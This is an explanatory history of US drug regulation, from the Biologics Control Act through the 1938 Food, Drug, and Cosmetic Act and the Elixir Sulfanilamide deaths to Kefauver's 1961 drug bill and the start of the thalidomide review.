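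Little of this testing had a clear basis in the act. After manufacturers and pharmacists asked for a common measure of antitoxin strength, the laboratory began supplying one in April 1905. In 1906 a new regulation required producers to test every lot of smallpox vaccine for germs, including a specific test for tetanus. Officials who ran the programme reported much less bacterial contamination and fewer badly sore arms after vaccination.

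The act did not test whether a medicine worked, and this caused trouble almost at once. Two weeks before the first regulations took effect, a company applied for a licence to sell a "serum" of urea and mercury as a cure for "blood poison". Officials thought it was a quack remedy and feared that a federal licence number on the label would help to sell it. They refused the licence on the ground that the company bought its ingredients from others, and so did not "propagate and prepare" the product as the act required. For years afterwards the Service read the act narrowly, partly to avoid licensing worthless medicines.

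The First World War led the United States to adopt government testing before sale, which Germany already required for antitoxin in 1902. In 1917 the head of the Service worried that spies might contaminate medicines, and asked whether the laboratory should test more of them. Its director, George McCoy, doubted that the threat of sabotage justified new checks, but he was unhappy with the quality of three commercial serums. The Service asked their makers to hold back each lot until the laboratory had cleared it. Regulations in 1919 allowed the Service to require this for any biologic, and by 1932 it was testing every batch.

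The Service also asked Congress to amend the act. A bill introduced in 1914 would have authorised standards of purity and strength and made it a crime to sell a contaminated biologic, even one from a licensed plant. This time the manufacturers' association objected, partly because it wrongly believed that the bill would let officials refuse licences for ineffective products. The House passed the bill only in December 1916, after the firms dropped their opposition, and the Senate never took it up.

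## Why did the 1933 food and drug bill stall?

The Biologics Control Act covered only vaccines, serums and similar products. Other medicines came under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, which banned adulterated and misbranded food and drugs from interstate trade. By 1933 even many manufacturers agreed that the 1906 act needed changing. On 12 June that year Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced a bill to replace it, and Congress took five years and a day to agree on a final version.

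The fullest account of those years is David Cavers's *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* (1939), which traces the bill through each of its versions. Cavers, a law professor at Duke University, had helped to draft the bill, and he warned readers that he was "a biased judge" of what its supporters achieved.

### What the 1906 act could not reach

The FDA, then part of the Department of Agriculture, enforced the 1906 act mostly by going to court after a product was on sale. It could seize the goods or prosecute the seller, but not merely because a drug was dangerous. A lethal medicine was legal if it met its maker's own standard of strength and its label was not false.

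False promises of a cure were almost as hard to stop. Under a 1912 amendment, the government had to prove that the seller meant to deceive, so a seller who believed in a useless remedy was safe. The maker of Banbar, a weed extract sold as a diabetes cure, stood trial under this rule and won. In another case, officials spent ten years and $75,000 to get tuberculosis claims removed from the label of a remedy once sold as a horse liniment.

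The act covered labels but not advertisements. *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (Junod, 2018) gives the example of Crazy Water Crystals, a laxative salt whose package described it only as a natural combination of minerals. On the radio, its seller recommended it for high blood pressure, arthritis and kidney trouble. The act did not cover cosmetics or medical devices. An eyelash dye called Lash-Lure permanently blinded at least one woman, according to the FDA's history page *Part II*. The agency's food standards had no legal force, so firms could sell "fruit" jam made from water, glucose, grass seed and colouring, according to FDA Consumer's *1938--The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1981).

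### Who wrote the bill

FDA officials had complained about the act for years, but successive administrations ignored them. Junod adds that nobody had wanted to admit its faults before Harvey Wiley, the chemist often called its father, died in 1930.

Franklin Roosevelt's election created the opportunity to replace the act. Soon after he took office in March 1933, the head of the FDA, Walter Campbell, met with the new Assistant Secretary of Agriculture, Rexford Tugwell. Campbell came to discuss the limits on lead arsenate, a poisonous insecticide that left residues on fruit, but he also explained what was wrong with the whole act. Tugwell, an economist and close adviser to Roosevelt, was already interested in consumer protection. According to FDA Consumer, he had the president's approval for a revision that same afternoon.

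A small group, mostly FDA officials (including Campbell) and Department of Agriculture lawyers, wrote the bill between late March and early June. Cavers and two other outside lawyers, Milton Handler and Frederick Lee, advised them. Most of the ideas came from the FDA, which knew from its lost cases where the old act failed. In an FDA (1968) oral history interview, Tugwell said he had taken an active part in the drafting. But Cavers, writing much nearer the time, says Tugwell left the drafting to others and advised only on major questions of policy.

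The group decided against a licensing system, under which companies would have needed permission before selling their products. Its task was to strengthen the law without changing the FDA's role as a policing body that acted after an offence. Cavers thought licensing would protect consumers much better if it could be made to work. But he was sure Congress would not have accepted it, and he doubted that anyone could yet solve the scientific problems involved.

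Tugwell remembered a long conversation with Campbell about a special clause for new drugs. He thought the lawyers had found it harder to write than the rest because it meant controlling a product before it reached the market. He believed, but wasn't certain, that the clause stayed in the draft until it reached Congress. He was probably wrong, because Copeland introduced the draft unchanged and Cavers describes no such clause in it. The bill did include a narrow power to require permits for foods such as oysters and crabmeat, which could pick up germs during processing and reach shops before inspectors could stop them.

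### A lesson in drafting

Officials met representatives of the drug trade on 27 April 1933 and of the food trade the next day, but did not show them any text. The officials wanted a bill introduced before the special session of Congress ended in June, and they thought that nobody could judge it properly from fragments. The trade representatives were disappointed. The chairmen of both agriculture committees then declined to take the bill, so officials offered it to Copeland, a doctor and former health commissioner of New York City. He introduced it as S. 1944 and later admitted that he had not read all of it.

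Cavers came to regard the hurry as a mistake. Nobody expected the bill to pass in that session, so its supporters gained little by introducing it then. If they had circulated the complete draft first, they could have made some of the changes that opponents later forced on them. Instead they aroused suspicion that they could never fully remove. Tugwell disagreed, and told an interviewer in 1968 that the opposition "was bound to happen anyway".

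*What the Food Manufacturer Thinks of S. 1944* (1933), by Laurence Burton, who edited a food industry trade journal, gives some support to Cavers's view. Burton accepted the bill's purpose but called the draft "a very inexpert attempt to attain a worthy end" and asked for a new one written with industry's advice. He feared that its broad wording left companies at the mercy of whoever was Secretary of Agriculture. A flour miller, for example, might read the ban on removing any "valuable constituent" from a food as an order to mill only wholewheat flour.

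Drafters could have fixed a problem like that quickly if someone had pointed it out. Other objections were more fundamental. Burton also opposed making companies list their ingredients, and he did not represent the drug trade, where some firms depended on claims that the bill would have made illegal. Showing industry the draft might have divided the bill's opponents, but it would not have persuaded all of them.

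Tugwell added to the difficulty by asking for a bill that was "as disagreeable as possible", so that its supporters would have something to give up. He could not later remember which provisions he had in mind, but the clause on drug advertising illustrates the risk that a bill with such demands will lose support before any bargaining starts. It classed as false any advertisement to the public that offered a drug for one of 36 named diseases. Cavers thought a list of about ten diseases would have worked almost as well. Opponents cited this clause more than any other as proof that Tugwell wanted to stop people treating themselves.

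### The press and the president

Publishers had a direct stake in the bill because they sold advertising space to the companies it would regulate. They also disliked a provision letting the government set quality grades for food, since shoppers who could compare grades might pay less attention to advertised brands. Copeland dropped the grades early in 1934, which ended much of the publishers' opposition.

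Even so, the public heard little about the bill. In five years the *New York Times* seems to have put it on the front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Tugwell described a deliberate press blackout. He exaggerated when he said that no large newspaper had supported the bill, since Cavers names three that did so consistently, including the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*. News of the Depression also competed for space. But popular magazines had campaigned hard for the 1906 act, and their silence this time is difficult to explain without the threat to advertising.

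The FDA could not respond with a campaign of its own, because federal law barred agencies from spending public money to influence Congress on a pending bill. Instead, it assembled an exhibit of products that the 1906 act allowed or made hard to stop, including Banbar, Lash-Lure and Radithor, a tonic that contained radium. A reporter who came with Eleanor Roosevelt called the exhibit the "American Chamber of Horrors", according to Junod. Ruth Lamb, the FDA's education officer and a former advertising copywriter, used the name for a book that helped win over women's organisations.

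Those organisations became the bill's most dependable supporters. They accepted compromises and worked harder after each one. Consumers' Research, a more militant group, attacked the bill from the start as too weak. When Copeland softened it in 1934, the group's criticism persuaded many liberals that the bill was no longer worth defending.

President Roosevelt approved the revision and sent Congress one message supporting it, in March 1935, but he never made it a priority. Cavers suggests that Roosevelt thought other bills more important and did not want to endanger them by pressing one with so many enemies. A food and drug law was also hard to present as a remedy for the Depression. Tugwell himself had urged Roosevelt to put economic recovery before reform, and Roosevelt reminded him of it.

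Tugwell still believed that Roosevelt could have gotten the original draft through Congress in 1933 by treating it as part of the emergency. He may have been right, since Congress passed a great deal that spring. But every congressional district had food and drug businesses, so Roosevelt would have been asking members to vote against local firms.

### Seizures, advertising and apples

By the spring of 1935 the argument had narrowed to three questions about enforcement. One was how many times the FDA could seize the same product. If officials thought a drug was dangerous or a gross fraud, they seized it in many places at once, which discouraged shops from stocking it. The maker then had to defend the product in courts across the country before any judge had decided whether it broke the law. This was effective against dishonest companies, but it was also a real burden on honest ones.

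The Proprietary Association, which represented the makers of branded medicines, led the campaign to limit seizures. Its allies in the Senate were Josiah Bailey of North Carolina, home of the company that made Vicks VapoRub, and Bennett Clark of Missouri, home of Listerine. Bailey proposed limiting the FDA to one seizure of a misbranded product until it won in court, unless the product was "imminently dangerous to health". He also moved drugs that were dangerous when used as directed into the misbranding section, so that the limit would apply to them.

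Few useless medicines were dangerous in Bailey's sense. Banbar, for example, was a harmless weed, but a diabetic who took it instead of insulin would die. Copeland alone argued against the amendments, and the Senate adopted them by 44 votes to 29, with both parties divided. The Senate passed the weakened bill in May 1935.

The dispute over advertising did more damage. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, already had power over false advertisements and wanted to keep it. But it could only order companies to stop making false claims. It also lacked the FDA's scientific staff and had often ignored advertising claims that the FDA had already forced off the same products' labels. As the bill grew milder, many leading advertisers and publishers came to prefer the FDA, and Cavers thought the issue might have faded if the FTC had not lobbied so hard.

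In June 1936, after forty minutes of debate, the House voted 151 to 27 for its own version of the bill, which left all regulation of advertising to the FTC. Negotiators from the two chambers settled most of their differences, but not who should regulate advertising. Copeland then proposed that the FDA should control only advertising that affected health. The Senate agreed, and the proposal went to the House late on the evening of 20 June. One member asked his colleagues whether they wanted to trust Tugwell or the FTC's Ewin Davis, who had once served in the House with them. The House rejected the compromise by 190 votes to 70, and the bill died when that Congress ended.

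Apple growers raised the remaining question of how far courts could review the government's regulations. Under the 1906 act, the FDA had to convince a jury, case by case, that a trace of lead or arsenic on fruit was harmful. The new bill would give the government's limits the force of law, so officials would only have to show that the fruit exceeded them. Tugwell had alarmed the growers in 1933 by lowering the limit for lead arsenate, though the Secretary of Agriculture soon raised it again. The growers wanted judges to weigh the scientific evidence afresh, although courts normally accepted an agency's findings if substantial evidence supported them.

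The growers' demand would have applied to other regulations under the bill, including those for drugs. It also attracted politicians who might otherwise have supported reform. Senator Homer Bone of Washington State, a progressive whom Tugwell counted as a friend, told him that nobody could prove lead poisoning had ever killed anyone. Congress had not settled the matter by autumn 1937.

### From S. 1944 to S. 5

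Copeland preferred to conciliate opponents rather than defeat them, and he rewrote the bill repeatedly. Tugwell thought Copeland had no interest in consumers. Cavers defended him, pointing out that a senator who wanted to betray the bill could have done so with far less work.

| Bill | Introduced | Some of its main features | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 1944 | June 1933 | Covered advertising, cosmetics and devices; required full formulas on the labels of most branded medicines | Copeland replaced it after hearings |
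| S. 2000 | January 1934 | Gave expert committees a veto over some regulations; required only the names of active ingredients | Copeland replaced it within weeks |
| S. 2800 | Early 1934 | Dropped food grades and the list of active ingredients | The Senate debated it for an hour |
| S. 5 | January 1935 | Restored full formulas, which the Senate cut back to a list of ingredients | Both chambers passed versions but could not agree |
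| S. 5 (new bill, same number) | January 1937 | Eased the limit on seizures; required labels to give the amounts of 19 risky drugs | The Senate passed it on 9 March 1937 |

Successive revisions weakened some of the bill's protections and strengthened others. Rules on drug ingredients disappeared in 1934, came back in 1935 and were stronger in 1937 than in the version the Senate had passed two years earlier. Other protections were permanently removed. For example, the 1937 bill no longer let officials challenge a medical claim for contradicting the general agreement of doctors.

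After the Senate passed the bill in March 1937, Copeland himself put into the record a strong criticism of it by fourteen women's organisations. Time magazine reported that the bill would not satisfy "earnest reformers". The House did not vote on it that year. Meanwhile, Clarence Lea, who chaired the responsible House committee, was trying to settle the advertising dispute in the FTC's favour by adding food and drug provisions to a separate bill.

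### Was a new law ever in doubt?

Cavers later wrote that there was "seldom reason to doubt" that Congress would pass some new law. He saw the supporters' main task as preventing an ineffective one. Industry's behaviour largely supports his account. Witnesses who attacked the bill often began by admitting that the 1906 act needed amending, and trade lawyers drafted milder bills of their own. Companies that depended on their customers' trust did not want to be known for blocking consumer protection, and they knew that its supporters would try again.

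But Cavers wrote this after the law had passed, when its passage could easily look inevitable. He also says in the same article that a less flexible sponsor might have lost the bill. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, writes that most of the arguments were over by 1937 but Congress had still stalled. Expecting a bill to pass eventually puts little pressure on anyone to pass it this year, especially when opponents can use the time to win further concessions.

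Cavers is probably right that the contest was mainly over content, but in the autumn of 1937 no one could have predicted when it would end. The Senate's bill was with Lea's committee that autumn when people began to die after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine that its maker had not tested for safety. In more than four years of redrafting, no version of the bill had required a company to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

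## What did the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths change in the 1938 law?

The deaths led Congress to require companies to send the government evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. They had much less effect on the bill's older disputes, two of which continued into 1938.

### An untested solvent

Sulfanilamide was the first of the sulfa drugs, which saved many people with streptococcal infections. Doctors had used it safely as a tablet or powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted a liquid version. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The solvent made up 72% of the finished product, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* (Coca, Coca-Asensio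 and Esteban Bueno, 2022).

Massengill's laboratory checked the raspberry-flavoured mixture for taste, smell and appearance, but nobody tested whether it was poisonous. Ballentine points out that a few simple animal experiments or a search of the medical journals would have shown that it was.

Massengill began shipping the elixir in early September and distributed 240 gallons. On 11 October the American Medical Association (AMA) heard from doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, that patients had died after taking it. The AMA's laboratory identified the poison, and the association issued warnings through newspapers and radio. The FDA learned of the deaths on 14 October from a doctor in New York. By the time its inspectors reached Massengill, the company had already sent telegrams to more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors. The company had asked for the product back without mentioning that it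 could kill, so the FDA insisted on a stronger message.

Almost all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search. At one business they went through 20,000 sales slips. A salesman in Texas told them where his stock had gone only after state authorities jailed him. A doctor in South Carolina claimed that none of his patients had died, though four had. An inspector found a bottle with the doctor's label on a patient's grave.

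The searchers recovered all but about six gallons. Junod cites an estimate that the full 240 gallons could have killed more than 4,000 people.

Soon afterwards, Cavers put the number of deaths at at least 73 and perhaps more than 90. Later, Wax (1995), in *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, counted 105, and Junod gave 107. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* lists 71 adults and 34 children, although popular accounts often stress that many of the victims were children.

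### A case that depended on one word

Selling a poisonous medicine was not in itself a federal offence, so the FDA seized the product on the grounds that its label was false. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol, and Massengill's product had none. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to seize it.

The agency made 25 seizures on this basis. Massengill had sent out 633 shipments, so the company's own recall and the cooperation of doctors, druggists and state officials probably brought back much of the elixir. The company later paid a $26,000 fine for its labelling violations, or about $250 for each death. It was the largest fine ever paid under the 1906 act.

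The company's owner, Samuel Massengill, said he did not feel "any responsibility on our part", because his firm had met a legitimate demand and made no error in manufacture. The law at the time did not require him to test the product. Watkins, the company's chief chemist, killed himself after learning of the deaths.

### A new clause for an old bill

The bill before Congress in 1937 would have made the seizures easier. Since 1933, Copeland's bills had included a provision that would have let the government act against a drug that was dangerous when used as its label directed. The elixir was also dangerous enough that Senator Bailey's limit on repeated seizures would not have applied to it.

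But the government could have used these powers only once the drug was on sale. Cavers thought it "quite possible" that the disaster would have happened even if Congress had already passed any of the earlier versions, and his judgement is more credible because he was criticising his own work. A ban on dangerous drugs might not have led Massengill to test its product, since the company already had a strong commercial reason not to poison its customers and had not even looked up the solvent. The 1933 bill would have required full formulas to be printed, which might have put diethylene glycol on the label, but few doctors would probably have recognised the danger when the firm's own chemist did not.

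Copeland responded by introducing a separate bill, S. 3073, during a short special session in the autumn of 1937. It barred companies from shipping across state lines any drug "not generally recognized as safe for use" unless the Secretary of Agriculture had found that it was "not unsafe". Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky introduced a similar but more complete bill, H.R. 9341. In April 1938 the House committee put Chapman's text, with minor changes, into its version of S. 5, the main food and drug bill. The Senate passed S. 3073 on its own in May, without debate, but the safety requirement became law through S. 5.

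The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act was therefore a pre-drafted bill in most respects, but its most important drug provision was written after the disaster. Copeland had a first version of that provision before the end of the year, which does not fit well with Cairney's view that it is too late to produce a new solution once a problem has attention. But he and Chapman had an unusual advantage because a large bill on the same subject was already before Congress. They had to write only one clause, and they had several months to do it.

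### Had the FDA already planned it?

Some evidence suggests that the idea of regulating sulfanilamide predated the deaths. According to a short article from the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy, medical journals warned about the drug as its use spread. The FDA investigated in the summer of 1937 and surveyed the drug's manufacturers. An outline for regulating sulfanilamide followed, but the plan did not take effect in time. Coca and colleagues, citing the historian Dale Cooper, write that the drug's commercial success had alerted the FDA to a growing regulatory problem.

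This shows that officials were worried about sulfanilamide, but not that they had a premarket clause ready. The outline concerned a single drug, and the article does not describe the outline's proposed controls. The FDA would have needed new powers from Congress to make companies prove a drug's safety before selling it. The outline might also not have addressed the danger at all, because the elixir's solvent, not the sulfanilamide, killed people.

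The other evidence for an earlier plan is Tugwell's uncertain memory of a new-drug clause in the 1933 draft, which Cavers's account contradicts.

The FDA's head, Walter Campbell, had known for years that untried drugs could be dangerous. After the elixir deaths, he reminded the public that dinitrophenol, a weight-loss drug, had killed and blinded people and was still doing so. According to Ballentine, he called for a law requiring that medicines be "safe to use under the directions for use". That wording fits the earlier bills' ban on dangerous drugs at least as well as it fits premarket review.

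The most likely explanation is that officials understood the problem and some had considered controlling new drugs before sale, but set the idea aside as impractical or politically hopeless. The deaths made such control politically possible but did not remove the scientific difficulties that had worried Cavers in 1933. The clause dealt with these partly by covering only new drugs and only their safety.

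### What the clause required

The 1938 act defines a "new drug" mainly as one with a composition that qualified experts do not generally recognise as safe (U.S. Congress, 1938). Because the definition refers to composition, a familiar medicine in an untried solvent could count as new. Under the act, Massengill would have had to apply before selling its elixir.

An application had to include:

- full reports of the investigations into the drug's safety
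- a list of its components and a statement of its composition
- a description of how the company made it and controlled its quality
- samples, if the government asked for them, and the proposed labelling

After a hearing, the Secretary of Agriculture could refuse the application if the safety tests were inadequate or failed to show that the drug was safe, if the manufacturing methods were poor, or if he had too little information to judge. The company therefore had to produce the evidence, a burden that the 1906 act had placed on the government.

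If the Secretary did nothing, the application took effect after 60 days and the company could sell the drug. He could extend this to 180 days from filing if officials needed more time. Under Copeland's S. 3073, a company would have had to wait for the Secretary to make a finding, however long that took. The enacted version protected companies from delays at a slow or understaffed agency, but it also allowed a dangerous drug to reach the market if nobody examined the application in time. The FDA's *Part II 1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act* calls the new system "pre-market approval", which is slightly misleading because a drug could go on sale without anyone approving it.

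The Secretary could suspend an application later if new evidence showed the drug was unsafe, or if the company had made false statements about something important. A company could appeal a refusal or suspension to a federal district court, but the court had to accept the Secretary's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them. The Secretary could also grant exemptions that let researchers receive unapproved drugs for experiments.

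Most of the act took effect a year after Roosevelt signed it, but the new-drug clause and the ban on drugs that were dangerous when used as directed took effect at once. Neither provision required a company to show that a medicine worked.

### What the deaths did not settle

Comparing the 1938 act with the drafts from before the deaths shows how limited their effect was on the rest of the bill.

| Provision | Before the deaths | Outcome in 1938 |
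|---|---|---|
| Evidence of safety before sale | In none of the food and drug bills | Added through the Chapman bill |
| Ban on drugs dangerous when used as directed | In Copeland's bills since 1933 | Kept |
| FDA control of advertising | In Copeland's bills since 1933 | Dropped; the FTC kept control |
| Limit on repeated seizures | Added by the Senate in 1935 and eased in 1937 | Eased further, until Cavers thought it harmless |
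| Wider court review of regulations | Sought by apple growers | Included in a weaker form |

In April 1938 the House committee also added a rule that labelling could mislead by leaving out important facts, including the consequences of using a product. Massengill's label had not mentioned diethylene glycol, but Cavers does not say whether the elixir prompted this rule. He thought the rule might prove to be one of the act's most important sections.

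In January 1938, about three months after the deaths, the House debated Clarence Lea's separate bill, which would give the FTC special powers over advertisements for food, drugs and cosmetics. Chapman and his allies tried to add civil penalties of up to $3,000 for false advertising, or $5,000 if the product was harmful. Lea replied that the FTC opposed the penalties and that they were "not the practical way to deal with business men". The House passed his bill by 107 votes to 10. The Senate accepted it in March, after Copeland admitted that the House would never let the FDA control drug advertising.

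The deaths were strong evidence for testing new drugs, but they did little to help Copeland's argument about who should regulate false claims. Doctors had prescribed the elixir to most of the victims, and it would have been just as deadly without any advertising.

The apple growers also kept campaigning for wider court review, and persuaded most of the House committee to let companies challenge a new regulation in any federal district court within 90 days. There were more than 80 such courts, and a ruling against the government in one of them could have stopped enforcement across the country for months or years. A few months after the elixir deaths, Secretary of Agriculture Henry Wallace, whose department was responsible for drug safety, wrote that it would be better to keep the 1906 act than to pass S. 5 with this provision. That would have meant losing the new-drug clause along with the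 rest of the bill.

The House passed the bill on 1 June 1938 with the provision intact. Negotiators from the two chambers kept it but revised it enough to meet many of the objections. The Senate agreed without debate, and the House gave its final approval on 13 June. Copeland died four days later of a condition that Cavers believed overwork had worsened. Roosevelt signed the act on 25 June.

### Was there a public outcry?

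According to the FDA's history page, "public outcry" reshaped the act's drug provisions and pushed the bill through Congress. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), Carpenter and Sin call this type of explanation the "tragedy narrative" of regulation, in which a dramatic event angers the public and elected officials respond with new rules. They trace it to work by Marver Bernstein and Anthony Downs.

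Cavers's evidence on press coverage makes this explanation doubtful. The bill's only front-page story in the *New York Times* appeared on 3 April 1935, two and a half years before the deaths. Neither the act's passage by Congress nor its signing by the president made the front page. Cavers suspected that only a small fraction of the public knew about the new law. Five months after it passed, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill.

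He counted entries under "Food and Drugs" in one newspaper's index, so his count measures coverage of the legislation and may miss reports about the elixir. Newspapers and radio stations did publicise the deaths. In November 1937 Time magazine quoted a federal agent who said that Massengill's staff "just throw drugs together" and sell whatever does not explode. The company publicly accused the magazine of spreading misinformation. A woman whose daughter had died wrote to President Roosevelt, asking him to prevent such sales.

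Both chambers of Congress passed resolutions asking the Department of Agriculture for a report on the disaster. Many people knew about the deaths, but there is little sign that they followed the bill or pressed Congress to pass it. Pressure came mainly from groups that were already involved. When the House committee adopted the apple growers' provision, consumer groups protested more strongly than they had over Bailey's amendments, and the AMA's journal also condemned the provision.

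Members of Congress may also have feared future publicity. Junod found an account in Ruth Lamb's papers of a rumour that Hollywood planned a film of the disaster, with Shirley Temple as a child victim. Lamb hinted that someone had invented the film to pressure Congress, and claimed that one of the last holdout senators was furious about it. Junod does not vouch for the story. It also fits the bill's progress poorly, because the Senate had passed S. 5 in March 1937 and the main delay since then was in the House.

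The deaths may have hastened the act, as Ballentine and Junod both believe, but the settlement of the dispute over advertising could have had the same effect. That dispute had killed the bill in 1936, and Congress resolved it in March 1938 by giving the House what it wanted. The House committee reported the food and drug bill the following month. The evidence that the deaths changed the act's content is much stronger, because the new-drug clause first appeared in bills that Copeland and Chapman introduced in response to the deaths.

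## How did Kefauver's bill on drug prices become a drug testing law in 1962?

The 1938 act made companies show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. Congress added the second requirement in October 1962, three months after most Americans first heard of thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in other countries. Much of the new law came from a bill that Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had introduced in 1961 to make medicines cheaper. Congress removed the parts most likely to lower prices before passing it.

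### The price hearings

Kefauver became famous in the early 1950s for televised hearings on organised crime, and in 1956 he ran for vice-president as a Democrat. *A Faded Passion?* (Scroop, 2007) describes his lifelong opposition to monopolies. Kefauver thought that competition among small producers kept prices fair and protected political freedom. From 1957 he chaired the Senate's Subcommittee on Antitrust and Monopoly, which investigated industries where a few large companies seemed to set prices without competing. It examined steel first and turned to prescription drugs in late 1959.

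A government study had already raised suspicions about antibiotics. Wilkening (2021) reports that three manufacturers produced 47.4% of them by 1956, and that marketing accounted for a third to half of the price. The leading broad-spectrum antibiotics had all sold for the same price as one another for a decade, according to the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy's *Remembering Pharmacy's Past Looking Back at Pharmacy and the Kefauver Hearings*. Executives correctly told Kefauver that identical prices did not prove price-fixing, but they did not persuade him.

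The hearings also uncovered a problem Kefauver had not been looking for. In the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, the agency's historian John Swann recalls a former company executive who criticised the industry's advertising and then said that some of the products didn't work. One company had promoted its nitroglycerin by citing a medical article about a quite different form of the drug.

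In June 1960 the head of the FDA, George Larrick, told the subcommittee that companies should have to prove a new drug's efficacy, meaning that it does what its maker claims. Accounts differ on who first had this idea. Theodore Ellenbogen, a lawyer at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (which then included the FDA), drafted most of the department's drug bills. In the National Library of Medicine's *Theodore Ellenbogen* (1974), he told the historian Richard McFadyen that officials had been planning such changes long before Kefauver took them up. McFadyen thought the hearings had pushed the department to act.

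The dates partly support McFadyen. Kefauver introduced his first drug bill on 15 June 1960, and the department sent Congress its own draft on 1 July. Ellenbogen wrote in a memo at the time that the department submitted it on a "crash" basis. The draft covered factory inspection, manufacturing standards, reports of adverse reactions and government testing of antibiotics. It left out efficacy, on which the department had not yet decided. Still, two sets of proposals for changing the 1938 act existed two years before thalidomide became news.

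### What the 1961 bill contained

Kefauver introduced a fuller bill, S. 1552, in 1961. Its main provisions were:

- **Compulsory licensing of patents:** after three years, the owner of a patent on a prescription drug would have to let any qualified competitor make the drug for a royalty of 8%.
- **Modified drugs:** nobody could patent a modified version of an existing drug, or a combination of drugs, unless the department found that it had significantly greater therapeutic value.
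- **Patent agreements:** an amendment to antitrust law would restrict companies' private agreements about drug patents.
- **Federal licences:** makers of prescription drugs would need a licence, which the government could suspend or revoke.
- **Generic names:** the department would give each drug a standard name, and labels would have to print it as large as the brand name.
- **Efficacy:** companies would have to show that a new drug worked, and no drug could go on sale until the FDA had approved it.
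- **Inspection and testing:** the FDA would have wider powers to inspect factories and would test every batch of every antibiotic.
- **Advertising:** advertisements to doctors would have to disclose a drug's adverse effects.

The provisions on quality also served Kefauver's aim of lowering prices. A doctor would prescribe a cheap generic drug only if he trusted its maker, and federal licences and inspections would give him a reason to trust it. The antitrust amendment came first in the bill because it was the only provision that gave the Senate grounds to send the bill to Kefauver's Subcommittee on Antitrust and Monopoly. The subcommittee held hearings in July 1961 and published them as *Drug Industry Antitrust Act*.

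The drug industry, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed the bill. Their main argument against compulsory licensing was that companies would spend less on research if they could not keep a discovery to themselves. Ellenbogen shared this worry but admitted he did not know what the effect would be.

He also found serious faults in the drafting. For drugs that did not need FDA clearance, the three years would run from the date of the patent application, and the Patent Office might take more than three years to grant the patent. Patents cover chemical compounds whatever their use, so a lawyer might avoid the rule on modified drugs by claiming another use for the compound. The efficacy rule had no transition period, so thousands of drugs that the FDA had already cleared for safety would have become illegal to sell until the agency cleared them again.

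Ellenbogen had written a competing draft and resented Kefauver's staff for ignoring his advice, so he was not a neutral judge. Still, the missing transition period was a real defect. Kefauver had a detailed bill by 1961, but Congress could not safely have passed it as it stood.

### The committee weakens the bill

President John F. Kennedy's administration supported the bill's aims but had reservations about its text. The department's official report took no position on the patent provisions and suggested changes to many others. Ellenbogen, who wrote most of the report, summed it up as "yes, but no!" The president's Council of Economic Advisers was sympathetic to compulsory licensing but refused to let the department quote it. Wilbur Cohen, the department's assistant secretary for legislation, later told McFadyen that he had favoured the idea in principle but thought Kefauver lacked the votes.

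By early April 1962 the Senate's patents subcommittee had set compulsory licensing aside. On 10 April, in *Letter to Senator Eastland on Pending Legislation Relating to Drug Marketing*, Kennedy (1962) urged James Eastland, the Judiciary Committee chairman, not to let this delay the rest of the bill. He also asked for additions, including reports of adverse reactions, a power to withdraw approval of doubtful drugs, and controls on barbiturates and amphetamines.

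Meanwhile, the department gave its own drafts to Representative Oren Harris of Arkansas, who introduced them in the House. The department would normally have sent the same bill to both chambers, but it sent no general drug bill to the Senate because Kefauver had lobbied hard against a rival administration bill. In its covering letter to Harris, the department described the drafts as ones he had requested.

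In June Eastland arranged a private meeting to settle the Senate's version. Ellenbogen and a colleague, Jerome Sonosky, represented the department and bargained with Lloyd Cutler, a lawyer for the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, while aides to Eastland and two Republican senators looked on. Ellenbogen had suggested inviting Kefauver's side, but Eastland refused. According to Ellenbogen, the drug companies by then wanted a law, within limits, because the hearings had given them two years of bad publicity.

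The committee took up the resulting amendments the following Monday. The amendments replaced federal licences with a requirement that drug makers register and undergo inspection every two years. A company would need "substantial evidence" that a new drug worked, but the amendments did not define the phrase. If the FDA did nothing within a set period, a drug could still go on sale automatically. Drugs already on the market could stay there indefinitely without evidence that they worked, as long as their makers did not change the claims on the label. The committee also struck out what remained of the patent provisions.

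Kefauver had not known about the amendments. He asked Sonosky for the department's position, and Sonosky replied that he was there only as a technician. Kefauver then left the room to telephone Cohen, who said he had never heard of the amendments. Kefauver attacked the committee on the Senate floor that day, and Eastland replied that he had spoken to high officials in the department.

The administration's position is still unclear. Sonosky said later that the department could "live with" the amendments. Ellenbogen insisted nobody had agreed to them, but he considered them better than the existing law and hoped the House would strengthen them. He also had private doubts about a stricter rule on efficacy. The FDA's deputy head had told the committee the agency would want "clear and convincing" evidence, and Ellenbogen feared that this would keep a good drug off the market whenever experts disagreed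 about it.

### Kelsey and the 60-day clock

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide under the name Kevadon. A West German company, Chemie Grünenthal, had developed the drug and promoted it as a sedative without side effects. Doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency about a month earlier.

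Under the 1938 act, Merrell could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the FDA acted. Kelsey thought the company's evidence read more like testimonials than clinical research and included too little about long-term use. Inadequate testing was a ground for refusing the application, although Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* says she could reject it only by proving that the drug was unsafe. But the government had to offer the company a hearing before refusing, all within the act's 180-day limit.

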